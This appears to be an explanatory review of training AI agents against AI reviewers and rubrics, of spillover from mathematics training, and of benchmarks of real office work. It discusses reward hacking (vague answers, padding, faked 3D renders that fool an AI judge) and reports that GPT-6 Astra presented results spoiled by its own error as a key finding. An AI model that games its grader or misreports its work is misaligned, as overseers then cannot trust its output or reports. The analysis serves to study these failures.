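Suppose a reviewer gets each yes-or-no verdict wrong 20% of the time, at random. An answer that meets a criterion then gets credit 80% of the time, and one that misses it gets credit 20% of the time. The better answer still scores 0.6 higher on average, compared with 1 higher under a perfect reviewer, so training moves in the right direction but with a weaker signal. This fits earlier work that Plesner and colleagues describe, in which random errors in up to 20% of the marks for programming tasks lowered the final score by only about a point.

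Suppose the reviewer accepts a vague mention of the right topic 70% of the time. The model can always mention the topic, but it can state the exact claim only 30% of the time. If failed attempts earn nothing, trying for the exact claim earns 0.3 on average and the vague mention earns 0.7, so training teaches the model to be vague. Before training, the model seldom wrote vague answers, so the reviewer may have made few such errors, and a test of its accuracy then would give little warning.

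An AI reviewer harms training when it scores some kinds of bad answer more generously than others, as in the bone marrow case. Adding a point to every attempt changes nothing, because GRPO compares attempts with one another.

This distinction explains why Mahmoud's weak reviewer did more harm over time, but the two experiments also differed in length. Plesner's team stopped after about 100 steps on medical questions and 50 on legal and financial ones. Mahmoud's team used about the same number of questions per step, and the model trained with their weak reviewer kept improving on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain. Plesner's team may have stopped before the damage appeared.

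The two teams' HealthBench results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Mahmoud's figures imply that the untrained model scored about 23%. By the end, training with the weak reviewer had raised this by about 4.6 percentage points, and training with the strong one by about 8.4. Plesner's team likewise found that training with most of its cheap reviewers was better than no training.

But HealthBench is also a rubric, and about three-quarters of its weight is for what an answer includes, so it can't show whether the answers got better overall. Plesner's team measured success only with rubrics and didn't test for reward hacking. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the most the researchers allowed, and many answers broke off before the end. The added length might be useful detail or the padding that Mahmoud's panel disliked.

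The panel's preference for the untrained model when judging without rubrics has another cause. Here the strong reviewer mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. More reviewers, or more accurate ones, wouldn't fix that.

Neither kind of error explains why Qwen3 8B failed as a reviewer, and Plesner's team couldn't identify the cause. Motwani's team successfully used an even smaller Qwen model to review its own stories, which suggests that comparing answers in pairs may help. But their version without pairs also did well on medical questions, so pairwise comparison can't be the whole explanation.

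### Cheap ways to limit the damage

Developers can penalise some kinds of exploitation directly. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average answer fell from about 3,900 characters to 1,800, and the average HealthBench score rose slightly. Such penalties work only for faults that a program can measure, and misleading sentences are harder to count than characters.

Automatic checks can also do part of the reviewer's work. In studies that Chen and colleagues surveyed, training that combined checkable rewards with rubrics did better than training on either alone. For the supplier report, a program could check the totals and confirm that each price appears on the cited page, so the agent would gain nothing by inventing a price. The AI reviewer would then judge the recommendation.

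A developer who can't prevent exploitation can try to stop training before it takes over. Mahmoud's team found a warning sign that requires no outside panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank early in training, as the model learned to follow the rubric without seeing it, and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

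### A small trial on following instructions

Rubrics work well for instructions such as "use no bullet points and mention the deadline twice", because checking them takes less subjective judgment. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 320 prompts with complicated instructions, using one of Google's cheaper models as the reviewer. The reviewing cost about $12. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30.

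The answers also became a third shorter, so AI review doesn't always produce padding. Experts wrote the rubrics, which covered what each prompt asked for, so there may have been less to gain from adding material.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers saved ten versions of the model during training and reported the one that did best on those same 81 prompts. When a different AI reviewer graded fresh answers, the gain fell from 0.039 to 0.023, and a gain that small could easily be chance.

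They also tested whether the training improved scores on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions when a program can check the result. Scores rose or stayed level on eight of the nine types of instruction, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, in punctuation. The overall gain wasn't statistically significant. Even a clear gain would only have shown that the model had become better at following explicit instructions, not that it could tell what a manager wants without being told.

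A reviewer's comments can also improve an agent without training. In the same work, a small model's reviews of ten scientific papers scored 0.47 against a rubric when the model had only a one-line instruction. Another model then rewrote the instruction using the reviewer's comments on them, and the score rose to 0.85, about the same as with an expert's instructions. A second reviewer also found a large improvement but still gave slightly higher scores with the expert's instructions. A firm could do this in an afternoon and read the new instruction before using it.

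### The test that would settle it

These experiments all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the best agents. Companies use similar rewards on larger models, as Amazon did when training Rufus-Air on open-ended answers. Plesner and colleagues also cite 2026 technical reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi when discussing rewards for style, consistency and length as well as correctness. But descriptions of companies' methods don't show how long quality keeps rising with the reviewer's score.

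To test whether training with an AI reviewer improves a model's work, a developer could train a leading model on a subjective office task, such as recommending a supplier, and save a copy every 50 steps until well after the reviewer's score stops rising. Experienced buyers would then compare each copy's reports with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which report or seeing the reviewer's rubric. They would also count false statements, because a persuasive report can win a comparison even if it contains an invented price.

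Motwani and colleagues collected human preferences of this kind only for the finished model, while Mahmoud and colleagues tracked quality throughout training but relied on AI judges. Collecting human preferences throughout training would take about 500 comparisons for each saved copy of the model. That gives a margin of error of around four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall in the buyers' preference from 70% to 60%.

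If the buyers' preference kept rising as long as the reviewer's score did, developers would have good reason to train much longer on work like this. If their preference peaked and then fell while the reviewer's score kept rising, repeating the run with a stronger reviewer and then with a better rubric would show which change, if either, delayed the peak. If neither did, more training against AI reviewers wouldn't be enough to make agents reliable at this kind of work.

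## Whether the gains reach work that has no single right answer

Training a small model on mathematics also improves its answers to open-ended questions, though less than training it on such questions directly. The best released agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects in 2025 and on 15.8% by mid-2026. Clients and employers would still reject most of these agents' work on tasks that call for judgement.

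### Two routes to better subjective work

An agent could get better at recommending a supplier in two ways. Practice on mathematics and code might teach it habits that help with almost any task, such as checking a figure before relying on it. Researchers call this transfer, or spillover. Or a developer could train the agent directly on recommendations, graded by an AI reviewer, and try to keep it from learning to pad its answers.

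If spillover is strong, fast progress on checkable work will also make agents better at subjective work. If it is weak, progress on each kind of subjective work will be delayed until developers have a reviewer good enough to train against.

Tests of released models can't separate the two routes, because a company's new model may have better pretraining, more practice on checkable tasks and more training against reviewers than the last one. The evidence on spillover comes from controlled studies, in which researchers train copies of one model in different ways. Nearly all of these studies use small models.

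### Training on one subject and testing on others

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

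The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%. It also raised the average on four other reasoning tests, covering science, code, planning and medicine, from about 30% to 51%. On four tests that need little reasoning, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1% for one of the copies trained by imitation.

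The last group matters most for office work, but more than half of its average gain comes from one test, CoQA, which involves answering questions about a passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by less than a point.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer as the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. This comes to 29% for the low-reasoning tests, but would be about 5% without CoQA. The untrained model scored only 10% on a simple reading test, which suggests that it often didn't answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. All eight tests outside mathematics have answers that a program can mark.

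*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) widened the training to six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when they were trained on a different subject. A firm's unwritten purchasing rules, by contrast, appear in no pretraining data. The study also found that choosing training problems by difficulty helped within a subject but harmed transfer to others. Developers often filter problems this way to save computing power, so they may be losing some of that transfer without noticing.

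Transfer also depends on which model a developer starts from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, taken from Huan's study. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model tries. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question, down from 3.24. About an eighth of its answers still took an approach that was missing from the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. In their mathematical model, training makes a rewarded strategy more likely on any task that resembles the training problems, whether or not it works there. For example, training on mathematics rewards settling on one answer, but a manager who asks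 for the best supplier may need to hear that the choice depends on how much a late delivery would cost.

Training helps more when it is closer to the test. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, on 1,700 agentic tasks written by experts. It improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the training data. It also improved in two harnesses it had not trained with. On software projects that take several hours, longer than anything in its training, it finished 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Those four extra tasks could be luck, but improvement on all six benchmarks is unlikely to be. The results show that an agent can apply what it learns from one kind of programming to another, but they are little evidence that it can apply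 it to work such as replying to an annoyed customer.

### Spillover into open-ended answers

The most informative experiment varied the training questions and the source of the grades separately. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 questions each. The questions came from mathematics competitions, a mixture of mostly scientific subjects, or open-ended conversations. The grades came either from a check against the correct answer or from a reward model, an AI model trained on people's choices between answers to give each new answer a single score.

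| Training questions | Source of the grades | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Mixed subjects | Correct answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
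| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The open-ended scores are the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to another model's. Practice on checkable mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 45% as much as direct training did, and the Arena-Hard score by 71% as much. The benefits of practising mathematics therefore do carry over to open-ended work, and for this model the effect was large.

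The gain from training on checkable questions also seems to level off. Another model, built on the same base and trained with 46 times as many of these questions, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two open-ended tests. But the gains from training on conversation kept growing as the researchers added more of it. A likely explanation is that the untrained model could barely hold a conversation, and any reinforcement learning taught it to give a proper answer. Leading models learned that long ago, so more training on mathematics may improve their writing less than the table suggests.

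*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) found a similar gap. A small model trained only on mathematics averaged 22.6 on open-ended tests, while one trained on both mathematics and open-ended tasks averaged 30.7. Rewards for the open-ended tasks came from comparing each answer's content and style with reference answers. This method might suit a firm that has good past reports to use as references, but it might work less well when a good answer looks nothing like them.

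In both studies, open-ended training also improved performance in mathematics. Yin's conversation-trained model scored within a point of the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, although its training included no correct answers. A developer who trains directly on subjective work may therefore lose little performance on other tasks.

The measurement is the weak point because Yin and colleagues used an AI judge instead of people to compare the answers. That judge may share biases with the reward model used to train the winner. They did check for the best-known shared bias, which favors long and heavily formatted answers. After Arena-Hard's adjustment for style, the conversation-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0% to 62.8%, though this adjustment can't detect confident but false claims.

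### Agents doing Epoch AI's own work

Studies of finished work can't show which route produced an improvement, but they come closer to what an employer needs to know. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the best agents of the time three tasks from his own job. They failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for much more testing of this kind, in which people judge realistic work, because conventional benchmarks were all running into the same problems.

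Epoch AI has since turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

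Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to an agent. All the work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Although Astra had evidence of its mistake, it reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No software test would have caught this, because the code did what Astra had told it to do.

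In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a graph with too much information to read easily. A designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Everything in a cluttered graph may be accurate, so the fault lies in the choice of what to include.

Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The 65% figure therefore excludes the task that agents do best.

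*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, excluding work that involves other people. The two verdicts are compatible, since a model can do most parts of a task at an expert's level and still spoil the result with one bad decision. Mollick adds that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This also makes them harder to train away with a rubric, because a rubric has to describe the fault.

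### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a larger test, built from 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index.

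When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the index with Scale AI, reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It says this rise took less than eight months.

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. In the newer runs, agents had over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved the draft or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on a project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a gain between models than the overall rise, since those two models used the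 same set-up apart from the budget.

The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match people's average verdict on older models, then used it on new ones. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice theirs. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, and the AI judge was poor at using the software needed to do that. Training an agent against this judge would risk teaching the agent to fake pictures.

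Agents are improving quickly at operating software, which may partly solve that problem, since a reviewer that can open and inspect any file would miss fewer fakes. The critic was useful despite the judge's faults because a critic only has to find something worth fixing, while a judge has to determine when the work is good enough.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Results on OpenAI's GDPval seem to differ from those on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and human experts choose between a model's work and a professional's. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) noted that, by February 2026, headlines announced that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with experts. At about that time, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was around 4%.

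Task length explains these failures poorly. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Ho's three tasks at Epoch AI took a person only 30 to 60 minutes each, according to gu-log, and the agents of early 2026 failed all three.

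The grading rule matters more. Suppose an agent and a professional each make a serious mistake in 40% of their reports, independently of each other. An expert who prefers the report without a serious mistake, and picks at random when both or neither have one, will choose each half the time, which counts as parity. A client who rejects any report with a serious mistake would still send back 40% of the agent's work.

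That client would also send back 40% of the professional's work. Epoch AI's published summary of its test doesn't include a similar human baseline, such as how many rubric items a new employee would meet on the first attempt. Employees usually get comments and a second try, so requiring agents to meet every rubric item on one attempt may be stricter than the standard for people.

But the grading rule can't account for the whole difference. The freelancers' work was good enough to sell, so an agent equal to them would score far above 16%. Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of work, because the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of 3D modelling, video and sound, which agents find hard to produce and harder to inspect. An agent that can write a memo as well as an expert may be unable to tell that the soundtrack of its video is out of sync.

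Context also affects how well agents do. A self-contained task comes with nearly all the information the agent needs. At Epoch AI, agents had to work out the organisation's preferences from examples, as a new employee does. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

METR compared grading methods on software tasks alone, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap in scores. Agents scored substantially lower when METR graded the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Automatic checks work best in programming, so if they overstate agents' usefulness there, they probably overstate it more in purchasing.

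GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 hard tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and marks the legal and financial ones all-or-nothing by default. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best score rose from 12% at the launch on 1 November to 19.3% by the end of the month, when GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead. They also criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, arguing that a test of leading models should concentrate on work valuable enough to justify the models' cost. That is reasonable for tracking the leading models, but a small firm that orders boxes would learn more from a test of ordinary clerical tasks.

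### Will agents cross the threshold one task at a time?

Hong and colleagues are optimistic. They argue that work meeting 65% of the requirements has limited value because someone has to find and fix the faults, but that as models improve, one task after another will become good enough for people to hand over. They give the chart task as an example.

On this reading, scores could rise for years while agents produce almost nothing an employer can use, and then agents could produce a great deal of usable work within a few model generations. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it completes the whole task only 12% of the time. The completion rate rises to 54% if the chance per requirement is 97%, and to 82% if it is 99%.

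A sceptic would say that the last few requirements differ from the rest because they depend on judgement. Agents in Epoch AI's test did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. If judgement improves more slowly than other skills, as Greenblatt argued about taste, the average could rise to 85% through gains on the easy requirements while the number of acceptable tasks hardly changed. The calculation above would then be badly wrong, because agents would fail the same one or two requirements every time.

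Epoch AI's October results fit both readings. Agents were worse at judgement than at coding, but results from a single date can't show whether that gap is growing or shrinking.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because it has scores from different dates and much of its work has no single right answer. Its scores rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, which rules out the strongest sceptical view, that agents have barely improved at subjective work. GDPx adds less, because its scores rose when new models came out that month, and it began with tasks hard enough that existing models scored 12%.

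The controlled studies give the sceptics some support. If spillover levels off, as it did in Yin's experiment, further progress on subjective work depends on direct training, and therefore on the quality of the reviewers. An AI judge that overstates the share of acceptable work by a factor of two or three isn't yet a safe guide for long training runs. The most plausible forecast is uneven progress, fastest where a reviewer can thoroughly inspect the finished work and slowest where the value of a good decision becomes clear only months later.

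### Measurements that would decide between them

The next score on the Remote Labor Index could show whether progress is following a fast trend or a slow one. Between the launch and mid-2026, the odds of success (successes per failure) grew about sevenfold. If they keep growing sevenfold every eight months, the best agent will reach about 58% in early 2027 and 91% late that year. If the score instead gains another 13 points every eight months, it will reach about 29% in early 2027 and won't pass 90% until 2030. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish 58% from 29%. The Center would have to keep the harness and the budget fixed, or rerun an older model in the new set-up, so that gains from a better critic or more spending aren't mistaken for gains from a better model.

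A total score still wouldn't show whether agents' judgement was improving as fast as their other skills. To measure that, Epoch AI could divide its rubric into items anyone can check, such as whether the numbers in a chart are right, and items that take experience to assess, such as whether an experiment could answer its question. It could then give the same tasks to each new generation of models and report both scores, along with the share of tasks that staff would accept unchanged. If scores on the judgement items rose as fast as the others, that would support the optimistic reading. If agents reached 95% on the easily checked items while their judgement scores stayed near the starting point for three or four generations, that would show judgement improving more slowly.

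Such a series needs more than 11 tasks, since with only 11, each task accounts for nine percentage points of the score. It should also keep tasks that agents have mastered. Dropping them makes room for harder work, but it holds the average down and hides the crossings that the optimists predict. Evaluators should see employees' work mixed in with the agents', without knowing whose is whose, because people may raise their standards as they get used to better agents.

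None of this would show whether the gains came from training on checkable tasks or from using AI reviewers. A developer could find out by training two copies of a leading model with the same amount of computing power, one only on checkable tasks and the other with AI reviewers as well, then having people judge both copies' work on the Remote Labor Index. If the copy trained only on checkable tasks did as well as the other, developers could improve an agent's choice of supplier without building a reviewer that can assess suppliers.
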